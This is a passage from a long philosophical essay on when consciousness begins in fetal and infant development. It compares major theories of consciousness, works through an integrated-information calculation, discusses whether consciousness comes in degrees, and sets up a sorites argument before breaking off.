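A theory of consciousness specifies what a brain needs in order to have experiences, so it should imply when a developing brain first becomes conscious. But there are several theories, and Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, who include leading defenders of rival ones, acknowledge in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* that the field has not converged on any of them. Researchers even dispute whether the theories are about the same thing. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers ran a survey asking which theories people found most promising, and respondents could choose more than one. Global workspace theory was the most popular, but only 39% chose it, while 26% chose integrated information theory, 22% higher-order theories and 19% recurrent processing theory. These theories are mainly about adult experience, and *Consciousness in the cradle*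 notes that few theories make unambiguous predictions about when consciousness begins.

### Global workspace theory

Much of the brain's work happens in specialised areas without the person being aware of it. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene later developed, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of these areas at once. A network of neurons with long fibres, mainly in the frontal and parietal cortex, spreads the information to them. Someone who consciously hears a familiar voice can remember it, name the speaker and turn round, because the systems for memory, speech and movement have received the information.

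Defenders of the theory call the start of a broadcast "ignition". Scientific American's *What Do Babies Really Know?* explains that when a picture flashes on a screen, the first response at the back of the brain depends on properties such as the picture's contrast, whether or not the viewer consciously sees it. A weak response soon dies away, but a stronger one reaches the long-range neurons, which send signals back to the visual areas and out to others. Those areas respond in turn, and above a certain threshold each round of signals produces enough activity to keep the next one going, even for a while after the picture has gone. Just below the threshold the activity fades, so a slightly longer flash can make a very large difference to what happens in the brain.

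The sharp threshold for ignition belongs to a network that already exists, so it doesn't imply that consciousness starts suddenly in development, at the first ignition. The long fibres of a developing brain grow over months. At first, a loud sound might set off self-sustaining activity in two neighbouring areas for a fraction of a second. Later, it might do so in five areas, and eventually across most of the cortex. Each of these events could have its own sharp threshold. To date the first conscious one, a theorist would have to say how many areas the activity must reach and how long it must last. *Consciousness in the cradle* points out that the theory's defenders have not specified precisely what makes a workspace "global".

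In the experiment with briefly flashed faces, for example, the babies' late response jumped at a threshold at every age tested, as ignition would, but it was stronger and faster in the older babies.

Different versions of the workspace theory give very different dates. Passos-Ferreira (2023), in *Are Infants Conscious?*, explains that Dehaene's model treats the P300 wave as necessary and sufficient for consciously perceiving something. On that version, a baby who never produces such a wave isn't conscious, and the experiment with faces provides evidence of consciousness only from five months. Lagercrantz and Changeux also use the workspace theory, but they think the necessary networks are too immature only before about 26 weeks of gestation, and that birth plays a large part in waking the baby. They describe the fetus as "mostly" unconscious, which allows for a brief broadcast before birth.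 Even one such broadcast would put the onset of consciousness before birth.

Reissland suggests that broadcasting could occur even in an immature brain. She cites recordings from mice in which responses to visual stimuli began in visual areas and then spread through the whole brain. This is weak support for early consciousness, since the mice weren't fetuses and activity can spread without ignition. The evidence for some sort of frontal and parietal workspace at birth is better, but without a definition of "global" it is uncertain whether that network is enough for consciousness.

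The theory may also be about access, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, rather than phenomenal consciousness. Falsaperla and colleagues classify it this way. If they are right, the emergence of the workspace could mark when a baby can first use what it perceives, and a simple feeling such as pain might come earlier. Many defenders of the theory would reply that a pain isn't felt at all if no other part of the mind has access to it.

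### Recurrent processing theory

Recurrent processing theory, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, holds that feedback between visual areas makes visual processing conscious. Signals from the eyes first travel forward through a series of these areas, which pick out edges, colours and shapes. The later areas then send signals back to the earlier ones. This feedback, or recurrent processing, binds the separate features into whole objects. On this theory, seeing doesn't require a broadcast to the frontal cortex.

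*Consciousness in the cradle* counts recurrent processing theory as a late-onset theory of visual consciousness, even though the theory needs only local loops in the sensory cortex. This is because anatomical evidence suggests that the visual system can't support recurrent processing before about seven months. The failure of the four-dot mask on younger babies fits this. The theory has the awkward consequence that a four-month-old follows faces with its eyes and reaches for toys without consciously seeing anything, unless a shorter loop is already working.

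Even if visual experience begins at seven months, other kinds of experience could begin earlier. The pathways for touch, smell and pain develop at different rates, and a baby without visual experience could still feel a pinprick. To date the start of consciousness with this theory, researchers would have to find the earliest sense with adequate feedback and decide whether feedback matters for pain as it supposedly does for sight.

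The amount of recurrent processing depends on how many fibres run backwards, how strong their connections are and how quickly they conduct, all of which can increase in small steps. Unlike the workspace theory, recurrent processing theory doesn't centre on a threshold that each percept has to cross, and as usually stated it doesn't specify how much feedback is enough. The first signal to travel back, like the first fibre from the thalamus, seems too small a change to bring experience by itself.

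### Higher-order theories and Passos-Ferreira's argument

A person can be in a mental state without being aware of it. Higher-order theorists conclude that a state is conscious only if the person represents themselves as being in it. In the best-known version, by the philosopher David Rosenthal, damage to a toe causes a pain state, which becomes conscious when it produces a suitable thought that one is in pain. This thought isn't a deliberate reflection and usually isn't itself conscious.

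This seems to require a lot of a newborn, who would need some concept of being in pain. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that infants therefore aren't phenomenally conscious. He argued that people think otherwise because they imagine having the infant's experiences and wrongly assume that the infant's states are like the ones they imagine. He also claimed that every kind of higher-order theory implies that infants aren't phenomenally conscious.

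Passos-Ferreira examines that claim and finds that it depends on the kind of representation a theory demands. There is no evidence that newborns have thoughts about their own mental states, so Rosenthal's version probably excludes them. She reaches no verdict on another version, which replaces thoughts with an "inner sense" that perceives the outputs of the other senses, because it is unclear whether infants have such a mechanism. But two other philosophers have tried to make room for infants:

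- Rocco Gennaro keeps the requirement for concepts but allows very simple ones. He cites evidence that infants have innate concepts of self, time, cause and body, and that they acquire concepts such as pain and hunger very early. They could then have primitive thoughts about their own states.
- Uriah Kriegel drops the requirement for concepts. On his theory, a conscious state also represents itself, and an infant might have this minimal inner awareness without being able to think about its mind.

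More recent theories replace the higher-order thought with a simple, non-conceptual estimate of how reliable the brain's own perceptual signals are. A baby could have such an estimate well before it could think about minds.

So Carruthers is wrong if he means that the basic idea of higher-order theories rules out infant consciousness, but it doesn't follow that these theories place the onset at or before birth. Gennaro thinks infants acquire mental concepts within the first year, and his theory still implies that a newborn who hasn't acquired any feels nothing when it screams. Kriegel's theory allows newborns to be conscious if they have non-conceptual self-representation, but it isn't clear what behaviour or brain activity would show this. If the requirement is weak enough for any baby to meet, it can't be used to date the onset.

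Passos-Ferreira also argues that the demanding versions are implausible. She says adults often have sensory experiences without any thoughts about them. A follower of Rosenthal can reply that the higher-order thoughts are there but unconscious, so nobody would notice them. Her other argument, taken partly from the philosopher Ned Block, is that the density of connections between neurons peaks at about three months in the sensory and motor areas, but not until about 15 months in the frontal areas associated with thought. She therefore finds it natural to suppose that babies have sensory experience first and thoughts about it later.

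That supposition is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Frontal areas can work long before their connections are densest, and a higher-order theorist could accept that sensory processing develops first while denying that this early processing is conscious. The argument is more persuasive when combined with the behavioural evidence that newborns feel pain. If that evidence is good, it counts against any theory that implies they can't feel pain.

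Higher-order theories, which tie consciousness to representing one's own states, may not give it a sharp beginning, because infants acquire concepts gradually. A baby might learn to distinguish hunger from tiredness, then to expect that crying will end the hunger, and only much later to understand that other people get hungry. At some stages in between, it may be unsettled whether the baby has a thought about its hunger or just a useful reaction to it. If consciousness requires only non-conceptual estimates of reliability, those could also improve gradually.

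### What phi measures

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from features that its defenders think every experience has. For example, an experience is unified, so a person sees a red triangle, not redness and triangularity separately. Under the theory, a conscious physical system must have corresponding features. It must affect itself, and do so as a whole, in a way that its parts wouldn't if they were disconnected.

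The quantity phi, written φ, measures this. Roughly, one cuts the system in two at its weakest point, treats the signals that crossed the cut as random noise, and measures how much less the system's present state is related to its past and future. If the cut makes no difference, φ is zero and there is no unified system. According to Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, a grain of sand has no φ. Neither does a network in which signals only travel forwards, however sophisticated its output.

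Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, give an exact formula. For the system's past, it is

φ = p × log₂(q ÷ q′)

Here p is the probability, given the system's present state, that it was previously in the state that the present one most strongly indicates. The probability that this previous state would lead to the present one is q, or q′ after the cut. A similar formula covers the system's future, and the smaller of the two results is used. The cut chosen is the one that does the least damage relative to the most that a cut of that kind could do.

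Many overlapping groups of neurons in a brain have some φ. If all of them were conscious, a person would have countless minds, each differing from the next by a neuron or two. The theory avoids this with a rule called exclusion. Among overlapping groups, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* explains that conscious systems therefore can't share parts. Two people in conversation form a system with some φ, but each of their brains has far more, so each person has a mind and the pair does not.

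The rule can divide even a small network into several conscious systems. Marshall and colleagues simulated eight connected units and found three: a ring of five, a pair, and a single unit that strongly influenced itself. They also built up the ring one unit at a time. Groups of two, three or four units always had a weak point where they could be cut, so φ stayed much lower until the fifth unit closed the ring.

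### How a smooth change can switch the conscious system

A made-up case with two units, A and B, shows how the formula and the rule work together. Each unit is on or off, and both are off now. A unit's chance of being off at the next step is 50%, plus 20 percentage points if it is off now or minus 20 if it is on. The chance also rises by *c* points if the other unit is off now and falls by *c* points if it is on, so *c* is the strength of the coupling between them.

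Suppose *c* is 10. Calculating φ for A alone takes three steps:

1. With both units off, A has an 80% chance of staying off. Replacing A's influence on itself with noise reduces this to 60%, the average of 80% and 40%.
2. The logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.6 is 0.415.
3. If A was equally likely to have been on or off before, the chance that it was off, given that it is off now, is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.667. Multiplying this by 0.415 gives a φ of 0.277. B has the same φ.

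For A and B together, the cut goes between them:

1. Replacing each unit's influence on the other with noise reduces each one's chance of staying off from 80% to 70%.
2. The logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.7 is 0.193, which makes 0.385 for the two units.
3. The chance that both were off before, given that both are off now, is 0.552. Multiplying this by 0.385 gives a φ of 0.213.

(The formula for the future gives larger numbers in both cases, so it doesn't matter here.) Each part has a higher φ than the whole, so A and B are two separate conscious systems. Increasing the coupling changes this:

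| Coupling *c*, in percentage points | φ of each part | φ of the whole | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 | 0 | A and B separately |
| 5 | 0.305 | 0.104 | A and B separately |
| 10 | 0.277 | 0.213 | A and B separately |
| 12 | 0.267 | 0.258 | A and B separately |
| 13 | 0.262 | 0.280 | A and B together |
| 15 | 0.253 | 0.326 | A and B together |
| 20 | 0.233 | 0.445 | A and B together |

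All the values of φ change smoothly with the strength of coupling, but somewhere between 12 and 13 points the whole overtakes its parts, and two conscious systems suddenly become one. The highest φ stays at about 0.265 across the switch, but it passes from the parts to the whole. At the exact strength of coupling where the parts and the whole tie, apparently nothing would be conscious, because Marshall and colleagues exclude overlapping systems with equal φ.

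Tononi and Koch make the same prediction about splitting a human brain. They say that if someone gradually weakened the signals along the roughly 200 million fibres connecting the two hemispheres, at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find this sort of abrupt change implausible in Roelofs's case of the joined brains.

### When integrated information would begin

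In a fetus, the connections grow instead of weakening. If patches of its cortex are at first closely connected within themselves but only loosely with each other, each patch might be a conscious system of its own. Frohlich has similarly speculated that a fetal brain could contain several minds. As the long fibres grew, the integrated information of the whole cortex would at some point exceed that of any patch. According to integrated information theory, the child's single mind would begin at exactly that point.

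That would not be the beginning of consciousness in the fetus, because the patches would already have been conscious. Under the theory, a system needs very little to have some experience. Tononi and Koch think that a light sensor wired to a one-bit memory has a tiny amount, and that some part of the brain probably has a little even in dreamless sleep. By the same reasoning, the first neurons to excite each other in a loop, at around seven weeks of gestation, might have some. Perhaps even the chemical feedback inside a fertilised egg would be enough.

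Giving this theory a single date is therefore a little misleading. *Consciousness in the cradle* classes it as an early-onset theory because a study using an approximation to φ implied that consciousness is present near birth. Passos-Ferreira also says the theory implies that newborns are conscious, though probably less so than adults. Both claims fit the theory, but they concern when a baby's brain has substantial integrated information, not when a human being first has any.

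The same problem affects a limit that *Consciousness in the cradle* draws from all four theories. The paper says they agree that the thalamus and cortex are important, so if consciousness needs this system to be working, it can't begin before 24 to 26 weeks. That is reasonable for the other three theories. Integrated information theorists do think the cortex produces the rich experience of adults, because it is so well integrated, but their definition of φ doesn't mention a cortex.

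No one can settle the matter by calculating φ for a fetus. Tononi and Koch admit that an exact calculation isn't possible in practice for any realistic system, since it would require comparing every group of neurons and every way of dividing each group. *Intrinsic units* extends the theory's requirements to the units themselves, so researchers also can't simply choose to treat a clump of cells as one unit. Related measures don't reliably rise with age. Frohlich and his colleagues found that the complexity of brain responses fell as fetuses matured. φ might rise and fall several times during a pregnancy, and the largest conscious system might form, break up and form again.

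### Making development a test for theories

Because most theories of consciousness include so little about development, some researchers have proposed judging them by how well they explain it. They reason that a fertilised egg has no brain, so it is not conscious if consciousness depends on a brain. A typical adult is conscious, so consciousness must arise somewhere in between. A good theory, they argue, should explain when this happens and what happens in the brain to cause it.

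For each theory, they ask how clearly it defines the change that makes an individual conscious, which parts or features of the brain the change involves, and whether the change is physical, structural or functional. They call the maturing of a brain area a physical change, the growth of connections a structural change, and the brain's becoming able to do something new a functional change.

Their main example is the self-organising metarepresentational account, a theory that the psychologist Axel Cleeremans and his colleagues published in 2020. It resembles a higher-order theory, but it is also explicitly about development, since Cleeremans thinks a brain has to learn to be conscious. The learning involves three loops:

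1. In the inner loop, the brain monitors its own activity and forms representations of it, all unconsciously.
2. In the perception–action loop, it learns to predict how its movements will change what it senses.
3. In the self–other loop, it interacts with other people and builds a model of the hidden states that explain their behaviour. It then applies this model to itself, and experience results.

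This theory explains how consciousness might arise in much more detail than the others do. The change is functional, in that the brain comes to have a model of itself. The theory is less specific about where in the brain this happens, and it has serious trouble explaining when. If the third loop depends on a full understanding of other people's minds, which children usually reach at three or four, then a two-year-old who burns her hand feels nothing. Cleeremans and his colleagues reject this conclusion, but they haven't given another date. They might say that a much simpler grasp of other people is enough, such as a baby's expectation, at a few months old, that its mother will smile back. But then they would have to explain why that is enough when anything less is not.

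The same three questions lead to a much earlier date under another theory, REFCON, which holds that consciousness depends on information being available for action, probably flexible action. Since a fetus first moves at about seven weeks and its nerves have reached their muscles by 12 weeks, supporters of REFCON tentatively suggest that it is conscious by then. The movements of a seven-week embryo are a poor example of flexible action, so this date doesn't follow easily from the theory. Even so, the two theories' dates are more than three years apart, although both theories are compatible with much of what psychologists know about adults. Studying development could be a good way to choose between theories if researchers could tell independently whether a fetus or a baby is conscious, but at present they often need a theory to interpret the tests.

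Like Frohlich, those who proposed the test claim that consciousness must have a first moment even if it emerges gradually. They imagine a meter for phenomenal consciousness and define its onset as the first time the meter reads above zero. Their premises establish only that the individual is not conscious at one time and is conscious at a later time. As with baldness, an exact boundary would follow only if the individual were either determinately conscious or determinately not conscious at every time in between.

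## Being more or less conscious, and why it is not being partly conscious

A fetus with any degree of consciousness, however low, is having some experience, so the onset of consciousness is already over. This is true even if consciousness increases gradually from zero as the brain grows. A low degree of consciousness doesn't show that the fetus is somewhere between having experience and having none, which is what "partly conscious" suggests.

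### Light, money and mass

In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares consciousness to a light. A lamp may be bright or dim, but it is on if it gives out any light. Similarly, experience may be more or less intense, or closer to waking or to dreaming, but a creature is conscious at a given moment if it has any experience at all. Simon accepts that consciousness may vary in intensity, but he denies that this makes statements attributing it more or less true. "She is conscious" is just as true of a woman with a faint itch as of a woman in labour.

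Money works in much the same way. As Schwitzgebel points out, a person with a single penny has money. Someone with a million pounds has more, but it is no truer that she has money. Being rich is different, because nobody can say exactly how much money it takes.

Some creatures could be more conscious than others without any being borderline cases of consciousness, and there could be borderline cases even if no creature were more conscious than another. The philosopher Andrew Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, compares the words "tall" and "scientist". Both have borderline cases, but one person can be taller than another, while nobody is "more scientist" than anyone else. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee adds the example of mass, which some things have more of than others, though everything either has mass or doesn't. It is easy to confuse differences in degree with borderline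 cases. The philosophers Powell and Mikhalevich (2020) suggested that sentience is "continuously distributed" among animals, and later acknowledged that they hadn't made clear how this related to whether sentience comes in degrees.

The examples of light and money don't show whether consciousness has a sharp boundary. Anyone with any amount of money has money, but it may be unsettled whether a half-printed banknote is money yet. Simon calls the comparison with light imperfect, since some would say it can be indeterminate at the quantum level whether there is any light. His case for a sharp boundary rests on a separate argument about what makes something a borderline case.

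The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith means the stronger idea in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021). He says that if experience came into being gradually, there must have been stages at which it was "partly present, partly absent", which is not true of a dim light.

### What a degree would measure

People who call one creature more conscious than another could be comparing several things. Lee's 2020 list includes the intensity, duration, complexity and precision of an experience, and the number of different experiences a creature can have. All of these come in degrees, but that doesn't mean consciousness does. Lee notes that trees vary in height, age and number of leaves, yet no tree is more of a tree than another.

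Intensity is perhaps the most natural candidate for what makes someone more or less conscious. A severe toothache is a stronger experience than a mild one, but it would be odd to say that a painkiller made the patient less conscious merely by dulling the pain. Richness of content has a similar problem. A man who turns from a crowded street to a blank wall sees less detail, but he is as conscious as before.

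IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?* links having more senses with a higher degree of perceptual consciousness. That is reasonable if "perceptual consciousness" means how much of the world a creature can perceive. The number of senses is a less convincing measure of phenomenal consciousness, because a woman who loses her sight has fewer kinds of experience but doesn't seem to have become less conscious.

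Wakefulness can vary separately from all of these, since a vivid dream may be richer and more intense than a drowsy morning. Experiences also vary in duration, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts by the clock or how long it seems to last. On either measure, a baby who sleeps dreamlessly for most of the day has less experience in a day than an adult, but may be fully conscious when awake.

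Jonathan Birch and his colleagues proposed five dimensions for comparing animals. One is unity, the extent to which a creature's experiences belong together. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* explains the others, which include the detail of perception, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience, and how well experience is connected over time. The resulting profile describes how consciousness varies among conscious creatures, but it wouldn't show whether a given fetus is conscious.

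Scoring creatures on several dimensions doesn't give a single ranking unless somebody decides how much each dimension counts. Suppose a hungry newborn, a hunting octopus and a drowsy adult have the following scores out of ten. The numbers are made up, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

| Creature | Intensity | Richness | Unity | Total, equal weights | Total, intensity counted twice | Total, unity counted twice |
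|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 9 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Octopus | 5 | 9 | 2 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Adult | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 22 |

With equal weights, the octopus comes first and the adult last. Counting intensity twice puts the newborn first, and counting unity twice reverses the original order. Equal weighting still involves a choice, because scoring unity out of twenty instead of ten would have the same effect as counting it twice.

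Counting the dimensions on which each creature ranks higher, without weighting them, does not put any creature first overall. The newborn ranks above the octopus on intensity and unity, the octopus above the adult on intensity and richness, and the adult above the newborn on richness and unity. So by this count each creature ranks above one of the others and below the third.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A second newborn with scores of 5, 1 and 3 would rank below the first however much each dimension counted, because it scores lower on all three.

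### The case against a single scale of levels

Neurologists often place patients on a single scale, from deep coma at the bottom to normal wakefulness at the top. In between are the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, and the minimally conscious state, in which they show limited or intermittent signs. In 2016 the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued that no single scale of this kind can describe how conscious people are.

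Bayne and his co-authors distinguish two families of dimensions of consciousness. One concerns which contents can enter experience at all, so that a sedated patient may perceive only fragments of what is happening in the room. The other concerns what the patient can do with those contents, such as report them or use them in deliberate action. If one patient does better on the first and another on the second, neither is simply "more conscious". *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (Páleník, 2024) reviews this argument and the replies to it.

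A later article, which Bayne co-wrote, applies the argument to psychedelic drugs. People who take them often have richer and more vivid perceptions and imaginings, while their attention and will are impaired, so there is no good answer to whether they should be placed above or below normal wakefulness. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, by Birch and his colleagues, raises the same difficulty for ranking birds, fish, octopuses and bees on a single scale. Lagercrantz and Changeux rely on this kind of scale when they compare a premature baby's level of consciousness to that of a rat or mouse. The baby could be higher than the rat on some dimensions and lower on others.

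Lee calls this the Ordering Objection and, as Páleník reports it, replies that having several dimensions doesn't rule out degrees. Health has many dimensions too. It may be impossible to rank a man with high cholesterol against a man with high blood pressure, but both are healthier than a man who has both problems and pneumonia. If only one way of combining the dimensions is acceptable, it ranks everybody, but if several are acceptable, we can rank only the pairs on which they all agree.

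The reply is correct, but it may apply to few cases. Lee also considers that consciousness may vary along very many dimensions. If a state must score higher on all of them to count as more conscious than another, almost no two states will be comparable. The second newborn was easy to rank only because the example used just three scores.

Bayne and his co-authors also raise what Lee calls the Determinacy Objection. Roughly, a creature either has a subjective point of view or it doesn't, so it can't have one to a greater or lesser degree. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers similarly calls phenomenal consciousness "all-or-nothing" and says that talk of degrees of it makes no sense. He points out that there is still definitely something it is like to be a patient who is barely awake as an anaesthetic takes effect. But a property can be definitely present and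 still come in different amounts, as mass does.

*Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* is sympathetic to describing consciousness along many dimensions, but it raises the practical objection that the details are still underspecified and that simple guiding principles are useful in science. Most experiments use single numbers, such as the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Still, *Just aware enough* (2026) reports that research on disorders of consciousness has increasingly abandoned single-scale models. A single number can be a useful sign that a patient is conscious without measuring how conscious the patient is, much as a thermometer can help show that someone is ill without measuring their overall health.

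### Lee's account of degrees

In 2020 Lee thought it best to avoid talking about degrees of sentience until someone had a better idea of what that might mean. He later defined the idea, saying that one creature is more conscious than another if it has more of whatever consciousness is.

Lee explains this by distinguishing a light from the room it illuminates. The light stands for subjectivity, which is what makes a creature feel some way at all. The illuminated room stands for phenomenal character, which is the particular way the creature feels. Two people may have the same subjectivity and very different experiences, just as identical lamps may light differently furnished rooms. Phenomenal character can vary in countless ways, but it makes little sense to say that one way of feeling is greater than another. Lee therefore thinks that claims about degrees of consciousness are best understood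 as claims about subjectivity.

He warns against measuring consciousness by the size of the room. A large dark room would then represent a creature with a good deal of consciousness but no experience. His own view avoids this result because he thinks even the smallest amount of consciousness is enough to make a creature conscious.

What would count as being more conscious depends on which theory is true. On integrated information theory, it would be having a higher value of a quantity called phi. On a workspace theory, consciousness would come from the workspace itself, and the thoughts in it would be what the creature is conscious of, so having more of them wouldn't make the creature more conscious. A workspace that reached more of the brain's systems might, but a supporter of the theory could also hold that a creature either has a workspace or lacks one. Lee concludes that nobody can yet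 be sure whether some creatures are more conscious than others.

So the account can't be used to rank a fetus against a newborn, or even to show that there is anything to rank. A sceptic might say that it gives "more conscious" a meaning only if the property behind consciousness comes in amounts. Lee could accept that, since he leaves open whether it does. Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017) defend a graded notion of consciousness, but it has four gradable aspects, so it still faces the problem of how to weight them.

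Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, defend the ordinary use of "more conscious" against the charge that it is meaningless. They argue that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard adjective, one that applies to anything with more than none of the relevant property. "Bent" works this way, since one pipe can be more bent than another, but even a slightly bent pipe is bent. This is good evidence that people who ask which animals are more conscious aren't misusing the word. It can't show that consciousness itself comes in amounts, because people could speak sensibly about amounts of something that turned out not to come in amounts.

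The research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute raises a harder case for Lee. It asks whether two pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness. If they could, one would have more of something though both hurt equally, and it isn't obvious what that something could be.

### Bostrom's fraction of a mind

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states of severe pain have two pains, not one. Otherwise, copying a suffering brain would add no suffering, and torturing somebody might do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed in another galaxy. If he is right, the amount of experience can double while the experience feels exactly the same.

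He next asks what happens while one mind is becoming two. To keep the example simple, he assumes that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences. An engineer could split such a computer lengthwise by putting insulation down the middle of every wire and component, until there were two computers running the same program in step. There are two ways to do this gradually:

1. The engineer fully insulates one component at a time. Once a large enough part of the computer has an independent twin, a fragment of the experience exists twice. More and larger fragments follow, but each one is either duplicated or not.
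2. The engineer puts a very thin sheet through the whole computer and slowly thickens it. At first signals nearly always get through, and at the end they never do. No part of the experience is duplicated before the rest, so there seems to be a stage at which all of it exists more than once but less than twice.

Bostrom asks whether there might then be 1.78 experiences. This sounds absurd, but he thinks the same puzzle arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each gate has only a 99% chance of giving the right output. About one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 such operations will contain no errors. Now suppose this computer runs a program that would produce experience on a reliable machine, and every gate happens to give the right output. The computer then passes through exactly the same states as the reliable one.

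The computer is running the program if its gates are almost perfectly reliable, but only mimicking it by accident if their outputs are completely random. Reliability can fall between these extremes in arbitrarily small steps. Bostrom finds it implausible that all the experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability. The experience also cannot vanish piece by piece, because all the gates are equally unreliable. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as the gates become less reliable, and that a computer might produce, for example, 0.85 of a mind.

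If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 units, it hurts just as it did before. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person suffers instead of two. The "partial" mind is therefore a fraction of a copy, and its experience isn't dim or fragmentary. A figure of 85% doesn't mean an 85% chance that a mind exists, or a mind with 15% of its contents missing.

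A fractional quantity of experience needn't be a borderline case of experience. Bostrom says in a footnote that his view is compatible with every system either having experience or not having it. On that reading, 0.3 units of pain is definitely some pain, just as thirty pence is definitely some money. His view could also make a sharp boundary between having experience and having none easier to accept, because the last step before complete randomness would remove only a tiny quantity of experience instead of a whole mind.

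The argument for fractions is weaker than the argument that two identical brains have two pains. Bostrom's case against a sudden loss of experience equally supports the view that it becomes indeterminate whether the computer is running the program. He acknowledges this and replies that fractions could then make our blunt concept of a mind more precise. But choosing a more precise concept doesn't show that there really is 0.85 of a pain. He also gives no formula for calculating the fraction from the reliability of the parts. For anyone who denies that a computer could be conscious, Bostrom says the argument could also be made with neurons.

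Bostrom doesn't offer infants as an example. As a baby develops, the content of its experience changes and the quantity might too, but the two changes would be hard to separate. Even if a fetus's neurons turned out to be less reliable than an adult's, the content of its experiences would presumably also differ, so a difference in quantity would be very hard to detect.

### What "a little conscious" could mean for a fetus

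Someone who says that a fetus is "a little conscious" could mean any of these things:

| Possible meaning | Would the fetus definitely be conscious? |
|---|---|
| Its sensations are faint | Yes |
| It has few kinds of sensation, with little detail | Yes |
| It has experiences only now and then | Yes, but only at those times |
| Its experiences are poorly unified | Yes, though there might be more than one subject |
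| It is drowsy | Yes, if being drowsy feels like something to the fetus |
| It has a small amount of whatever consciousness is | Yes |
| It has a fraction of a unit of experience, in Bostrom's sense | Yes, if any quantity above zero is enough |
| It is a borderline case of consciousness | No, but it wouldn't definitely be unconscious either |
| Its brain has some of the structures that consciousness needs | Not necessarily |
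| The speaker thinks that it may be conscious | Not necessarily |

Published claims fall under different rows of the table. When Lagercrantz calls a newborn conscious "at a minimal level", he seems to mean that its experience has limited content. He and Changeux call the fetus "mostly" unconscious, which is most naturally read as a claim about time. Frohlich's comparison with a light bulb on a slowly turning dial suggests that experience can be faint. Sal-Sarria and colleagues give a range of 23 to 28 weeks for the structures that consciousness needs, not for experience itself.

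Different evidence is relevant to each claim. Recordings of sleep and waking could show that a fetus has few opportunities for experience, but not that its experiences are faint. Incomplete connections from the eyes might limit what it sees without making a pain any weaker. A doubtful result in the two-tone test is a reason to be unsure whether the fetus is conscious, not evidence that it is conscious to a low degree. For example, a one-in-ten chance that a fetus feels severe pain is different from certainty that it feels a pain one-tenth as bad.

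Birch (2018), in *Degrees of sentience?*, discusses a similar problem with zebrafish larvae. If the larvae are sentient, it seems right to protect them, but it also seems right for researchers to use them in place of adult fish. Birch thinks a framework with degrees of protection could reconcile these reactions. Whoever designs it would have to decide whether a larva gets less protection because its pains are weaker or because it is less likely to have any.

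Most of the meanings in the table also don't answer the question of onset. If a fetus has faint, sparse or brief experiences at 30 weeks, it has already become conscious. Whether it did so at an exact moment depends on the step from no experience to the faintest experience, and that question would remain even if everyone agreed on how much the fetus feels at 30 weeks.

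## The argument from small steps and the case for an indeterminate start

Birth at full term comes about 266 days after fertilisation, or 22,982,400 seconds. A body grows very little in one second, so it is natural to think that no single second could take a developing human from having no experience to having some. But anyone who accepts this seems bound to deny that newborns are conscious:

1. At second 0, the fertilised egg is not conscious.
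2. For every second n, if the developing human is not conscious at n, then it is not conscious at n + 1.
3. Therefore, at second 22,982,400, the newborn is not conscious.

Getting from the egg to the newborn takes nearly 23 million applications of the same rule of logic. If there is no consciousness at second 0, there is none at second 1, so there is none at second 2, and so on. The step premise also works backwards. If the newborn is conscious, so was the fetus a second earlier, and eventually so was the egg. By ordinary logic, then, it can't be true that the egg is not conscious, that the newborn is, and that no single second makes the difference. (Anyone who doubts that newborns are conscious can extend the series to a child who describes her dreams.)

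Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the original is usually credited to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. The argument is that one grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap either.

The argument is tempting only if neighbouring cases hardly differ in whatever the property depends on. Consciousness depends on the brain rather than on age, and a brain can change a good deal in a second. An alarm clock can wake an adult from dreamless sleep to full alertness in that time, and a fetus might wake as quickly. One solution is to ask about the capacity for consciousness instead, since the fibres that support it grow over days and weeks. Another is to use shorter steps. Perkins, in *Vagueness and the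 Philosophy of Perception*, divides the months of development into picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Even the fastest nerve impulses, at about 120 metres a second, travel only about the width of an atom in a picosecond.

Perkins thinks that asking for the first conscious picosecond is "embarrassing", like asking for the exact moment someone becomes old. The embarrassment is a reason to suspect that "conscious" is vague, but not a proof, because people might also be embarrassed by a question that has an exact answer they could never discover.

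### Four accounts of the last unconscious second

A few philosophers accept sorites arguments and conclude that there are no heaps. The same reasoning about consciousness would imply that no baby or adult is conscious. Most philosophers reject the step premise, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

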